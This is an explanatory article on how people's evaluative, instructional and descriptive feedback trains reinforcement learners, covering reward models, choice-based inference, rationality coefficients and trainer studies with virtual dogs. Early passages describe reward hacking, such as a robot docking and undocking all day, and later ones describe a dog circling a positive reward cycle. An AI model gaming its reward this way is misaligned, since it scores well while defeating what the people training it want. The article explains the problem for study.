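# Evaluative, Instructional and Descriptive Human Feedback in Reinforcement Learning

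## Three ways a person can teach a reinforcement learner

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from the consequences of its own actions. The program (the *agent*) observes its situation (the *state*), takes an *action*, and then receives a new state and a number, the *reward*. Nobody tells the agent in advance which actions are right, so it tries different ones and learns to favour those that lead to more reward. Researchers have used the method to train backgammon programs, simulated gliders that climb on rising air and, more recently, the large language models behind chatbots.

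The reward can come from the rules of a game or from a person. People can teach a learner by judging what it did, by telling or showing it what to do, or by describing in general terms what they like.

*Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical household robot whose maker has programmed it to plug itself into an outlet, but which must still learn whether its owner wants it to charge in the living room or the kitchen. Suppose the owner wants the living room. The robot's *state* includes its location, its remaining charge and who else is in the room. Its *actions* are things like driving through a door or docking. Its *policy* is the rule by which it chooses an action in each state, for instance "below 20 per cent charge, go to the nearest outlet". A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in all or part of a run, such as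 leaving the hall, passing the sofa, entering the kitchen and docking. A *reward function* is a rule that assigns a number to behaviour, higher for what the owner wants more.

If *s* stands for a state and *a* for an action, the total reward of a trajectory τ, its *return*, is

R(τ) = R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

where γ is a number between 0 and 1; below 1, later rewards count for less. The agent searches for the policy with the highest return on average. Nothing in this procedure checks the reward function itself. If the function is wrong, the agent will optimise the wrong thing, and may do it very well.

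### When nobody can write the reward down

A reward function for backgammon is easy to write, with one point for a win and nothing otherwise. It is harder to write one for a household robot or a car in city traffic. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists what can go wrong when designers try. If they reward intermediate steps, the agent may collect those rewards and never finish the job. If they penalise mistakes in a game, the agent may quit early to avoid the penalties. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on the given reward while defeating its purpose. For example, a robot rewarded each time it docks might well dock and undock all day.

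Kaufmann and colleagues think it is usually impractical for a person to score every action, because it takes constant effort, the learner has to wait for each score, and people have trouble scoring consistently. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the approach their survey covers, the person gives feedback only now and then, on some of the agent's behaviour. From that feedback a second program, the *reward model*, learns to estimate the person's reward function. The agent then trains on the reward model's scores, so the person doesn't have to supply them all. Some methods skip the reward model and adjust the policy directly from the feedback.

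### Evaluating, instructing, describing

The older distinction in the field is between evaluative and instructional feedback. *Evaluative feedback* rates the action the agent took. It doesn't show whether another action would have been better, so the agent must try others to find out. *Instructional feedback* gives the correct action, and in its pure form it doesn't depend on what the agent did. Ordinary supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples that someone has labelled with the right answers, uses instructional feedback, while basic reinforcement learning uses evaluative feedback.

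A robot is learning which of the five rooms in a home its owner wants it to charge in. If the owner says "Bad robot" when it charges in the kitchen, that rules out one room and leaves four to try. "Good job" when it charges in the living room is more useful, but the robot still cannot tell whether the owner would have preferred the study. "You should have gone to the living room" ends the search, and the owner could have said the same thing if the robot had gone to the study or the bathroom.

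"I don't like seeing you in the kitchen" fits neither category well. It is a judgement, but not of any particular thing the robot did, and it names no action to take instead. Sumers and colleagues treat it as a separate kind, *descriptive feedback*, which is a general statement about what is good or bad that is not tied to a single action or run.

They separate the three kinds by what a remark refers to. Their learner assumes that the owner's reward function adds up weights on *features* of behaviour, such as being in the kitchen. "Good job" refers to the trajectory the robot has just completed, so the learner credits every feature of that run, including the hall and the sofa. "You should have gone to the living room" refers to actions the robot could have taken, and the learner has to work out which actions the owner means before it can credit their features. The paper calls this kind "imperative"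 because the owner is in effect giving a command after the fact. "I don't like seeing you in the kitchen" refers directly to a feature, so the learner can lower that feature's weight without consulting any trajectory.

The description covers more behavior than the other two remarks but is less specific about what the robot should do. It applies to sweeping and loitering in the kitchen as well as charging there, but it doesn't specify where the robot should charge. On the careful reading that Sumers and colleagues give it, the problem is the robot and the owner being in the kitchen at the same time, so a robot that charged there at three in the morning, while the owner was elsewhere, would have complied.

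People use all three kinds without prompting. Sumers and colleagues paired 208 participants as teachers and learners in a game. The learner steered a robot to collect coloured shapes, and only the teacher could see what each shape was worth. After each round, the teacher could send any chat message. An automatic classifier detected evaluative messages in 63% of rounds, descriptive ones in 34% and instructional ones in 6%. The low share of instructional messages probably reflects the game more than how people teach in general, because it is harder to spell out the best path through scattered objects than to write that pink squares are good.

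### Six types

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) splits evaluative, instructional and descriptive feedback into two types each, which gives six types specific enough to program. In each pair, one type is absolute and the other is relative.

| Kind | Type | What the owner might do | What the reward model receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluative | Rating | Give last night's run 7 out of 10 | A stretch of behaviour and a number |
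| Evaluative | Comparison | Prefer Monday's run to Tuesday's | Two stretches and which is better |
| Instructional | Demonstration | Steer the robot to the living room by remote control | The demonstration, as better than random behaviour |
| Instructional | Correction | Take the run that ended in the kitchen and redo it from the hall onwards | The old and the new stretch, with the new one as better |
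| Descriptive | Description | Give "charging in the kitchen" a score of minus 5 | A typical state and action of that sort, and a number |
| Descriptive | Descriptive preference | Prefer living-room charging to kitchen charging in general | Two such typical cases and which is better |

Metz and colleagues define a demonstration as a sample of optimal behaviour that does not depend on anything the agent did. A correction starts from something the agent did and only has to improve on it. The descriptive types are the least settled. Metz and colleagues accept that any declarative statement about the task could count as descriptive feedback, but they narrow it to judgements about features so that a reward model can use it.

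The three kinds also capture only one of the ways in which feedback varies. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed 141 papers and arrived at nine dimensions. The person's intent is one of them, and it has a fourth possible value, none at all, as when the owner merely grimaces at the sight of the robot by the fridge. The other eight cover:

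- whether the person expresses the feedback explicitly or implicitly
- whether the person volunteers it or answers a query
- whether it concerns one thing or relates several
- whether it is about particular behaviour, about features, or about the circumstances of the feedback itself ("my eyesight is bad")
- whether the person has observed the behaviour in question or is imagining it
- how long a stretch of behaviour it covers
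- how many options the person has to choose from
- whether it is the learner's only signal

*Granularity* means how finely a person places feedback in time, how specific its content is, and how fine its scale of values is. A learner can usually learn more from finer feedback, but Kaufmann and colleagues point out that people often find it tedious to give.

### Two hard cases

Suppose a robot is in the kitchen and its owner says, "You should have gone to the living room." This is worded as an instruction, but it is also an evaluation because it implies that the kitchen was worse. Metz and colleagues included this comparison in their 2025 definition of a correction, which counts a change to a stretch of behaviour as a correction only if the new stretch is better than the old one.

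A designer can use either half of the message, as Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2023) note in *RLHF-Blender*, which describes an interface for collecting several types of feedback. The designer can train the policy directly on the correction, or turn it into a comparison in which the corrected trajectory is preferred to the original. Kaufmann and colleagues found both treatments in the literature. A policy trained to copy the correction learns to go to the living room rather than any other room, whereas a reward model trained on the comparison learns only that the living room is better than the kitchen, so the study could still be better than either.

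In their 2025 experiments, Metz and colleagues turned both corrections and demonstrations into comparisons. They paired each demonstration with a run of random behaviour and labelled the demonstration as better. They could do this because they adopted a formal model that treats feedback as a person's choice from a set of options. Four of the six feedback types, including demonstrations and preferences between recordings, therefore trained the reward model with the same comparison formula. The other two, ratings and descriptions, gave it numbers to predict.

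A single update can use a correction as both evaluation and instruction. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains software agents on whatever happens right after each action, including the user's next message, such as "you should have checked the file first". A judge model rates the agent's last action several times as good (+1), bad (−1) or neither (0), and the majority vote becomes the reward for the action as a whole. The judge also checks whether the message contains a usable correction and, if so, condenses it into a short hint. The system adds the hint to the original prompt, computes the probability the same model now gives to each word or piece of a word, and trains the agent towards those probabilities.

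Rubrics also blur the boundary between description and evaluation. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) defines a rubric as a structured set of criteria for judging performance along several dimensions. A rubric describes a goal, which makes it a clear case of description. During training, however, an evaluator, often another language model, uses it to score the agent's output on each criterion, and the system combines the scores into one number, a list of numbers, or a preference between two outputs.

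Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, do this for language models that answer medical and scientific questions. In one version of their method a judge model marks each criterion as met (c = 1) or not met (c = 0), and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

They set the weight *w* at 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall. The robot's owner might write a rubric with three lines: charges in the living room (essential), keeps out of the kitchen (pitfall), leaves the cable tidy (optional). Charging in the kitchen with a tidy cable scores 0.3 / 2.2, or about 0.14. Charging in the living room with the cable in a heap scores 1.9 / 2.2, or about 0.86. The learning algorithm treats these scores as ratings, just as if the owner had set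 them by hand with a slider. In another version, the judge reads all the criteria together and returns a single rating from 1 to 10, without marking each criterion separately.

These rubrics also mix the three kinds of feedback. In the main experiments, a language model wrote them from reference answers, which are a kind of demonstration. The instruction therefore became a description and then an evaluation before the agent learned from it. Constitutional AI, a method in which written principles guide a model's judgements of other outputs, is hard to classify for the same reason. In their 2024 taxonomy, Metz and colleagues list it twice, under description for its principles and under evaluation for its preferences.

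Whether feedback is evaluative, instructional or descriptive therefore depends on both its wording and how the learner uses it. The wording still sets limits, because discarding information is much easier than supplying it. A designer can reduce an instruction or a description to a score, but cannot recover a detail such as the living room from "Bad robot". Wang and colleagues built their system around that limit. When a user writes only "thanks, looks good", the judge records a vote and extracts no hint, since a hint forced from such a message would be poor and would make training unstable.

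## What each kind of feedback reveals about what the person wants

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats any feedback as a choice among options. For example, an owner who steers the robot around a rug could have steered it across, and one who switches it off could have left it running. The learner infers which reward functions would have made the person's choice sensible. Metz and colleagues adopted this formal model.

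### Feedback as a choice

The designer has to supply a *choice set* C, the options the designer assumes the person chose from, and a *grounding function* ψ, which maps each option to robot behaviour. The grounding function is necessary because a reward function scores trajectories, and a sentence or button press is not a trajectory. For an off switch, ψ maps pressing it to the trajectory in which the robot follows its plan up to that moment and then stands still. It maps not pressing the switch to the full plan.

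The probability that a person with reward function r picks option c is then

P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′))),

where the sum runs over every option c′ in the choice set. (If an option maps to several trajectories, the formula uses their average reward.) Better options are more probable, but no option has a probability of zero. The *rationality coefficient* β sets how reliably the person picks the better one. Each extra point of reward multiplies an option's odds by e^β, which is about 2.7 when β = 1. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows they almost always pick the best option.

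Jeon and colleagues justify the exponential form by starting from the economist Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for an option that is good enough. If a designer assumes only that a person falls short of the best reward by some average amount, the most random distribution consistent with that assumption is exponential, and a larger shortfall means a smaller β. This is a good reason to use the rule when the designer knows nothing more about the person, but it isn't evidence that people behave this way.

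The learner then applies Bayes' rule. It starts with a probability for each candidate reward function, multiplies it by the probability that a person with that function would have made the observed choice, and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

P(r | c) ∝ P(c | r, C) · P(r)

To combine several pieces of feedback, the learner multiplies in one factor for each, and each type of feedback can have its own β.

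| Feedback | Options | Behaviour each option maps to |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two recordings | The recording itself |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have shown | The trajectory itself |
| Correction by hand | Every push the person could have given the robot's arm | The planned motion, bent smoothly to pass through the new position |
| Language | Every sentence the person might have said | An even mix of the trajectories that fit the sentence |
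| Off switch | Press it or do nothing | Stand still from now on, or finish the plan |
| Rating | Every score on the scale | The trajectory under judgement, whatever the score |

With only two options, the rule becomes the *Bradley-Terry model*, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and which most RLHF systems use to train their reward models:

P(first preferred to second) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (r₁ − r₂)))

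Only the difference between the two rewards matters here. Anything that adds equally to both cancels out.

Ratings fit the scheme badly. In the version that Metz and colleagues give, every score maps to the same trajectory, so the choice rule would make all scores equally likely and the learner could infer nothing from them. Metz and colleagues avoid this problem by training a reward model to predict the score instead of using the rule. For praise and punishment, Jeon and colleagues assume that the person is comparing the robot's run with the one they expected, which is a substantive claim about what people mean by "good".

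### A rug and a goal

Jeon and colleagues illustrate their method with a robot that has to find its way around a rug, and a smaller version can be worked out by hand. A route either crosses the rug or doesn't, and either reaches the goal or doesn't, which makes four routes. Crossing the rug is worth +1 or −1, reaching the goal is worth +1 or −1, and a route's reward is the sum. This gives four possible reward functions, and the learner starts with a probability of 0.25 on each. That is two *bits* of uncertainty, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. The owner actually wants the robot to avoid the rug and reach the goal. Let β = 1.

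In a comparison, the owner watches two recordings that both reach the goal, one of them by crossing the rug, and prefers the one that avoids the rug. If the rug is bad, the route that avoids it is worth one point more, and the owner picks it with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) = 0.73. If the rug is good, that probability is 0.27. The learner's probability that the rug is bad therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.73, which reduces its uncertainty about the rug by 0.16 bits, from 1 to 0.84. The learner finds out nothing about the value of the goal, because both routes reach it.

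In a demonstration, the owner chooses among all four routes and steers the robot along the clean route to the goal. Under the true reward function, that route is worth 1, the two routes with both features or neither are worth 0, and crossing the rug without reaching the goal is worth −1. The probability of the demonstration is therefore e / (e + 1 + 1 + e⁻¹) = 0.53. Under the other three reward functions it is 0.20, 0.20 and 0.07. Because these four numbers sum to one and the learner initially considered the four reward functions equally likely, they are also the probabilities it now assigns to those functions. The learner gains 0.32 bits, exactly as much as from two comparisons, one about the rug and one about the goal.

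The **description** "The rug is bad", taken literally, eliminates both reward functions in which the rug is good. This provides one bit of information, three times as much as the demonstration, but none of it concerns the goal. The learner now gives the true reward function a probability of only 0.50, slightly less than after the demonstration, because the two remaining reward functions are equally likely.

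The literal reading also assumes that the owner never misspeaks, and the description's big lead depends on that assumption. Suppose the learner instead treats the remark as a choice between "avoid the rug" and "cross the rug". The routes that fit the first sentence are worth one point more on average than those that fit the second, so the owner picks the right sentence with probability 0.73. The gain then drops to 0.16 bits, the same as for the comparison.

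**The off switch.** Suppose the robot heads for the goal across the rug and the owner switches it off at the rug's edge. Stopping is worth 0 to this owner. Carrying on is also worth 0, because crossing the rug loses one point and reaching the goal earns one, so the owner was equally likely to leave the robot running. The learner now gives a probability of 0.44 to "both bad", 0.06 to "both good" and 0.25 to each of the mixed cases. Bits measure how far the learner's beliefs have narrowed, and beliefs can narrow around the wrong answer. Here the learner has gained 0.24 bits, more than from the comparison, but it still gives the true case a probability of 0.25.

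The ranking depends on β. The gains in bits are:

| β | Comparison | Demonstration | Literal description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 1.88 | 1 |

The demonstration is more informative than the literal description above a β of about 2.1. It is more informative than the comparison at every β, but only because this world is small. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) found that in larger gridworlds comparisons are more informative than demonstrations when people choose unreliably, even if they are equally unreliable at both. An unreliable demonstrator with many options will often pick one that has little to do with the question, whereas a comparison can leave such options out.

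The same reversal occurs here with a small change, if we add 96 routes that wander about the room without touching the rug or reaching the goal. At β = 1, a demonstration then yields 0.03 bits on average, against 0.16 for the comparison. At β = 5, the demonstration again yields more information, with 1.3 bits against 0.94.

### What each kind leaves open

If the weights can be any numbers, not just +1 and −1, even a perfectly reliable owner's demonstrations can leave their preferences unclear. Demonstrating the clean route to the goal shows that the rug has a negative weight and the goal a positive one, but not which weight is larger in magnitude. An owner who minds the rug slightly would give the same demonstration as one who would rather the robot never reach the goal than cross the rug, so repeating it doesn't help the learner tell them apart.

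*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that several reward functions often fit the data equally well, even when the data are infinite, and identifies which ones do so for demonstrations, comparisons and other sources. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For instance, doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. The ambiguity about the rug is also harmless unless somebody blocks the clean route.

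The owner could show whether reaching the goal is worth crossing the rug with one comparison, between a trajectory that does both and one that does neither. A person can compare any two trajectories, including two mediocre ones, whereas a demonstration only ranks the best trajectory above the others from the same starting point. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* that unlimited comparisons therefore narrow down the reward function further than unlimited demonstrations, corrections or emergency stops. With only five queries, though, demonstrations narrowed it down most in their test environment, because each one implies many rankings. Both results assume a teacher who makes no mistakes.

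Larian and colleagues also prove that unlimited feedback of every kind may not be enough if it all comes from one environment. If every route to the goal in a home crosses the rug, and no other route touches it, the learner can only discover the combined reward for reaching the goal and crossing the rug. To separate the two, it needs feedback from a home with a different layout. Their algorithm first picks a set of complementary environments, then picks the questions to ask in them. In a 6×6 gridworld, policies trained on the resulting reward functions lost no reward in ten held-out layouts, while feedback from randomly chosen questions led to losses.

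The other kinds of feedback also leave things out. In Jeon and colleagues' gridworld, a correction reveals that the rug is bad but nothing about the goal, because every corrected path still ends there. An off switch reveals only whether the person prefers the robot's upcoming behavior to its standing still. Saying "the rug is bad" doesn't reveal how bad it is, or anything about what the person didn't mention. Because β and the reward appear in the rule only as a product, the learner cannot distinguish a person who cares a lot but chooses carelessly from one who cares little but chooses carefully.

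### When the assumed options are wrong

Suppose a laundry basket blocks both of the routes that avoid the rug, and the robot's model of the room doesn't include it. The owner steers the robot over the rug to the goal because there is no other way to get there. A learner that assumes all four routes were open assigns a probability of 0.73 to "rug good". With the right choice set, it would have learned only that the goal is probably good, since both remaining routes cross the rug.

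*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed the cheaper, larger packet next to it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will conclude that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

Freedman and colleagues simulated people demonstrating routes through gridworlds containing lava. They gave the person one random set of possible routes and the learner another, then measured how much worse the learner did than one with the right set. The median loss was zero for every type of mismatch, but the mean loss was 2.06 points for one type and 0.23 or less for the others. In that type, the learner's set included a best route that the person didn't have and lacked some routes that the person did have. The person might choose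 the less bad of two terrible routes, and if the learner's set lacked the worse one, their choice could look like the worst available. The learner then inferred that the person wanted long routes through lava, the opposite of the truth. The largest single loss was 24.7 points.

Freedman and colleagues advise erring on the side of assuming too many options, but the evidence for this is thin. When the best route was open to both the person and the learner, assuming extra routes gave an average benefit of only 0.04 points, and that test used randomly drawn choice sets, which they call unrealistic. In a less random test, they simulated a person who thought the word "goal" meant that a route had to end there, and so never considered a better route that avoided the lava. The learner assumed the person had considered and rejected that route, and lost 0.67 points. The laundry basket example also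 involves assuming too many options.

Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, object to the choice set on practical grounds. Nobody can sum over every possible behaviour when the learner is a neural network that takes video as input, and a choice of one option cannot express a ranking or a demonstration of what to avoid. They replace the choice set with partial orderings of trajectories the learner has observed. A good demonstration ranks above whatever the agent does, a bad one ranks below it, and the person can also rank demonstrations against each other.

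This removes the need to guess which unseen options the person had in mind. It doesn't help with the laundry basket, because if the agent later finds a clean route to the goal, the ordering still ranks the owner's trip across the rug above that route.

### When β is wrong

Designers often set β to 1 for every person and every type of feedback. Ghosal and colleagues tested estimating it instead. They gave simulated people a known reward function, collected a little feedback, and picked the β that best explained it. They then used this β to learn an unknown reward function. When the simulated people were very unreliable, the fitted β did much better than the default and nearly as well as the true value.

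Overestimating β is worse than underestimating it. Suppose the owner's finger slips and they pick the recording with the rug. A learner that assumes β = 1 still gives "rug bad" a probability of 0.27 and can recover after a few more comparisons, while one that assumes β = 5 gives it less than 0.01. If the owner chooses correctly, the learner with the lower β still favours the right answer, but less confidently. Ghosal and colleagues prove that after a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises, and they recommend guessing low.

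Fitting β can also partly compensate for some systematic errors. It helped when the simulated people were short-sighted or noticed only the most intense moments of a run, though often much less than a correct model of the bias would have. It didn't help when the simulated people overestimated the chance of good outcomes. In a study with seven people, fitting β improved learning from demonstrations, which the researchers had made difficult with slippery controls. It made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The study was small, and the method requires people to give feedback as if an assigned goal were their own, which may be hard to arrange outside a laboratory.

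One β per person or per type of feedback may still be too coarse. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) lets β vary with the question, because some differences are harder to notice than others. If people split evenly between two chatbot answers, the answers may be equally good, or one may contain a serious error that half the voters missed. The Bradley-Terry model treats both cases as a small difference in reward.

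This can reverse a ranking even when the majority is right about every pair. Suppose A is better than B and B is better than C. About 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 88% prefer B to C because C's faults are obvious. No set of scores reproduces all three percentages, and the best Bradley-Terry fit puts B above A because B beats C by such a wide margin.

More votes don't solve this, because Xing proves that any reward function can account for the observed percentages, given suitable assumptions about people's default habits, such as favoring longer answers. Even when the learner knows how attentive people are, halving their attention roughly quadruples the number of votes needed to tell which of two options is better.

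Xing looked for signs of the problem in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. If a single score per model explained the votes, any cycles in the preferences would be due to chance. Across 15,001 votes on 32 models, cycles made up 4.2% of the variation, compared with the 2.5% expected from chance. The excess is statistically solid but small, and inattention may not be the cause, because pooling votes from many people on many questions can create cycles by itself.

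If choices alone cannot show which choices to trust, another source of information is needed. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, use a language model to estimate how likely each preferred answer is to reflect a known cognitive bias, such as sticking too closely to a first impression. They lower β for preferences that are more likely to be biased, so those preferences affect the reward model less. They tested the method on simulated feedback that favoured the biased answer three times out of four. Before this training, the model gave the unbiased answer 42.4% of the time. Training with a fixed β reduced that to about 1.7%, while training with an adjusted β raised it to 67.6%.

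The fixed β had little chance in this test because it raises or lowers the learner's confidence in all the votes together, and three out of four votes were still wrong. The adjusted version depends heavily on the judge. It gained more than 80 percentage points on each of the 21 biases that the judge recognised over 85% of the time, and at most one point on the four where the judge was close to guessing. Horter and colleagues also used known correct answers to tune the method. They acknowledge that letting a language model decide which of a person's stated preferences to discount risks being paternalistic, but defend the practice because they limit it to errors that psychologists have documented.

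### Whether the person is teaching

An owner who knows that the robot is learning may act differently from one who is only trying to complete a task. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, give the example of a robot that knows it may walk on pavement and has to learn whether it may walk on grass. If grass is allowed, a person who only wants to reach the other side is equally likely to take either, while a person who is teaching always takes the grass to show the robot that it is allowed.

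Suppose the person takes the pavement. If the robot's designer assumed an ordinary walker, the probability that grass is forbidden rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If the designer assumed a teacher, it rises to 1, because a teacher would have walked on the grass if it were allowed. That certainty is unjustified if the person was only walking.

Milli and Dragan prove that, whatever the task, it is safer for a robot to assume that a person is just doing the task than to assume they are teaching. A robot that makes this assumption does at least as well with a teacher as with someone who is just doing the task, because the teacher chooses actions to help that robot. No other robot can do better with someone who is just doing the task, because this one has the right model of the person. So mistaking a teacher for someone who is just doing the task never turns out worse than the reverse mistake.

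They then used data from an earlier experiment in which 60 people steered through a grid whose coloured tiles were either safe or costly. Some earned points only for their own moves. Others knew that a learner would watch them and that they would also earn the learner's points. In both groups, the robot that assumed nobody was teaching identified the safe colours at least as accurately as the robot that assumed people were teaching, although its small lead among people who were trying to teach was not statistically significant.

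Part of the reason is that people differ. The teaching model was the better fit for only 70% of the people the researchers asked to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated that mixture, the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching fell to 90%. That would still have left it ahead, so people must also depart from the model in ways that the researchers could not identify. Giving the robot a model that predicted people's moves better didn't improve its inferences.

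All of these methods assume that the owner already knows what they want. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a person who is still finding out. At each step they choose by the same exponential rule, applied to their current estimate of their own reward function. The model requires the total error in those estimates to grow more slowly than the number of choices, so that the average error shrinks towards zero. An owner might keep the robot off the rug for a week and then realise that they don't mind it being there. The model doesn't cover an owner who never realises this. For one who does, the first week's choices are evidence of what they believed at the time, and later choices are a better guide to what they want.

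## What people mean when they reward or punish an agent

A robot that has always charged in the kitchen tries the study instead. Its owner would most like it to charge in the living room, but the study is an improvement, so the owner presses a button that sends the robot a +1. Designers have read such a signal in three ways:

- It is a reward, like a point in a game, and the robot should collect as many as it can.
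- It means that charging in the study was correct.
- It means that charging in the study was better than what the robot usually does.

This owner meant only that the study was better than usual. If the robot treats the +1 as "correct", it may stay in the study permanently. If it treats the +1 as a point to accumulate, it will look for whatever makes the owner press the button most often.

### Three learning rules

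A designer who treats the +1 as a reward can feed it straight into an ordinary reinforcement learner. One common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow if the agent takes action *a* in state *s*. After each action, it moves that estimate a little towards what happened:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [h + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here *h* is the person's feedback, *s′* is the next state, the maximum is over the actions *a′* available in *s′*, and α sets the size of the adjustment. Because of the γ term, an action that gets no feedback itself gains value if it leads to praise later.

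Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, leave that term out. Their framework, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), learns to predict the trainer's feedback to each action. In its simplest form, the rule is

Ĥ(s, a) ← Ĥ(s, a) + α · [h − Ĥ(s, a)]

and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction Ĥ. It doesn't add up future feedback, because Knox and Stone assume that the trainer has already considered where an action leads. An owner who sees the robot turn towards the kitchen can object at once, without waiting for it to dock. When the trainer gives no feedback, the agent learns nothing, since the trainer may have looked away or may simply be satisfied.

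A TAMER agent doesn't need to experiment randomly to discover new actions, as long as the trainer knows which ones are good. If the trainer keeps punishing an action, the agent's predicted reward for it eventually falls below that of another action, which the agent then tries. People used the first version of the framework, which Knox and Stone (2008) describe in *TAMER*, to train a Tetris program to clear more than 50 lines on average by its third game. The best programs that learned without a trainer took about ten times as long.

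To read the +1 as "better than usual", a designer needs a measure of how much better. Let Q^π(s, a) be the average return if the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows its policy π, and let V^π(s) be the average return if it follows π from the start. The *advantage* of the action is the difference:

A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)

Suppose that charging in the living room is worth 10 to the owner, the study 6 and the kitchen 0. The advantage of each room then depends on the robot's habits:

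| What the robot usually does | Living room | Study | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always charges in the kitchen | +10 | +6 | 0 |
| Kitchen half the time, living room half the time | +5 | +1 | −5 |
| Always charges in the living room | 0 | −4 | −10 |

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) point out in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* that good animal trainers give feedback in this pattern. These trainers praise a half-right action while it is still progress and punish it once the animal can do better, as in the study column. They also praise the right action less as the animal masters it, and react more strongly to bigger changes in behavior.

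Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), puts the person's feedback *f* where similar algorithms put an estimate of the advantage:

θ ← θ + α · f · ∇ log π(a | s)

The symbol θ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers, and the gradient ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in which to change them to make the action more likely. Praise therefore makes an action more likely, punishment makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. COACH does not predict feedback. If the feedback equals the advantage, the policy converges to a local optimum, which no small change would improve. However, a trainer cannot look inside the robot to compute the advantage and has to judge the robot's habits by watching it.

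### The dog that never goes home

In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) tested whether people give feedback that a learner that tries to collect rewards could use. They asked 39 people to train virtual dogs to walk along a path to a house without stepping into the garden. Each of 24 dogs took a single step on a small grid, and together they covered every possible step. After each step, the participant set a slider that ran from a mild electric shock (−1) to a few delicious treats (+1), with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between.

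The researchers then added up the feedback for a six-step loop in which the dog goes up twice and right along the path, then down twice through the garden and left to where it began. People gave the six steps an average total of +1.20, and 36 of the 39 gave a positive total.

A dog that seeks the most total reward would never go home under this feedback. Suppose the trainer gives +0.5 for each of the three steps along the path, −0.5 for each of the two steps into the garden and +0.5 for stepping back onto the path. One circuit earns 4 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = +1. The dog can always earn one more point by going round again before walking home, so it keeps circling. Researchers call such a loop a *positive reward cycle*.

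If the dog discounts later rewards steeply enough, it will go in. Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, found that steep discounting was necessary when people trained agents to reach a goal, and attributed this to people's tendency to praise more than they punish. But a learner that discounts steeply can hardly plan ahead. At γ = 0, it considers only the next piece of feedback, and the Q-learning rule becomes TAMER's.

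At the edge of the garden, a TAMER dog predicts feedback of +0.5 if its next step is along the path and −0.5 if it is into the garden, so it stays on the path. A COACH dog learns from each scolding to enter the garden less often and from praise to stay on the path. Neither dog has to weigh the punishment against praise it could earn later. If the trainer's feedback were exactly the advantage, a dog that already behaves perfectly would also gain nothing from circling, because no action would have a positive advantage.

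Of the trainers, 92% said that a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by four rounds of praise than nothing at all, which is roughly the same trade-off as in the loop. This suggests that they didn't think dogs were unable to look that far ahead.

The participants meant different things by their feedback. They fell into two groups of 17, with five people in neither. One group rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones. The other rewarded the dog for being on the path even when it was walking away from the house, though most of these people had mentioned the house when they described the task. A reward-collecting dog could exploit this feedback by pacing up and down the path. TAMER has trouble with it too, because the dog cannot tell which way to walk if both directions earn equal praise. Only one of the 39 participants gave feedback suited to a learner that collects rewards.

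Judging isolated steps by 24 different dogs is an unusual way to teach, so Ho and colleagues had another 37 people train one dog over eight simulated days. The researchers scripted the dog to improve over the first five days, walk home perfectly on the sixth and seventh, and follow the loop on the eighth. This time, 24 of the 37 people gave the loop a positive total, and the average total was +0.67. Their ratings of the dog's ability closely matched its scripted performance, with an average correlation of 0.93. They also praised correct steps less as the dog improved, but continued to praise them throughout.

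This only partly fits the advantage. If feedback were an advantage, praise should fall as the dog learns, and it did. But on the eighth day, after two perfect days, correct steps should have earned nothing and steps into the garden should have earned punishment, giving the loop a negative total. Apparently, some trainers were weaning the dog off rewards while others were still telling it that it was right.

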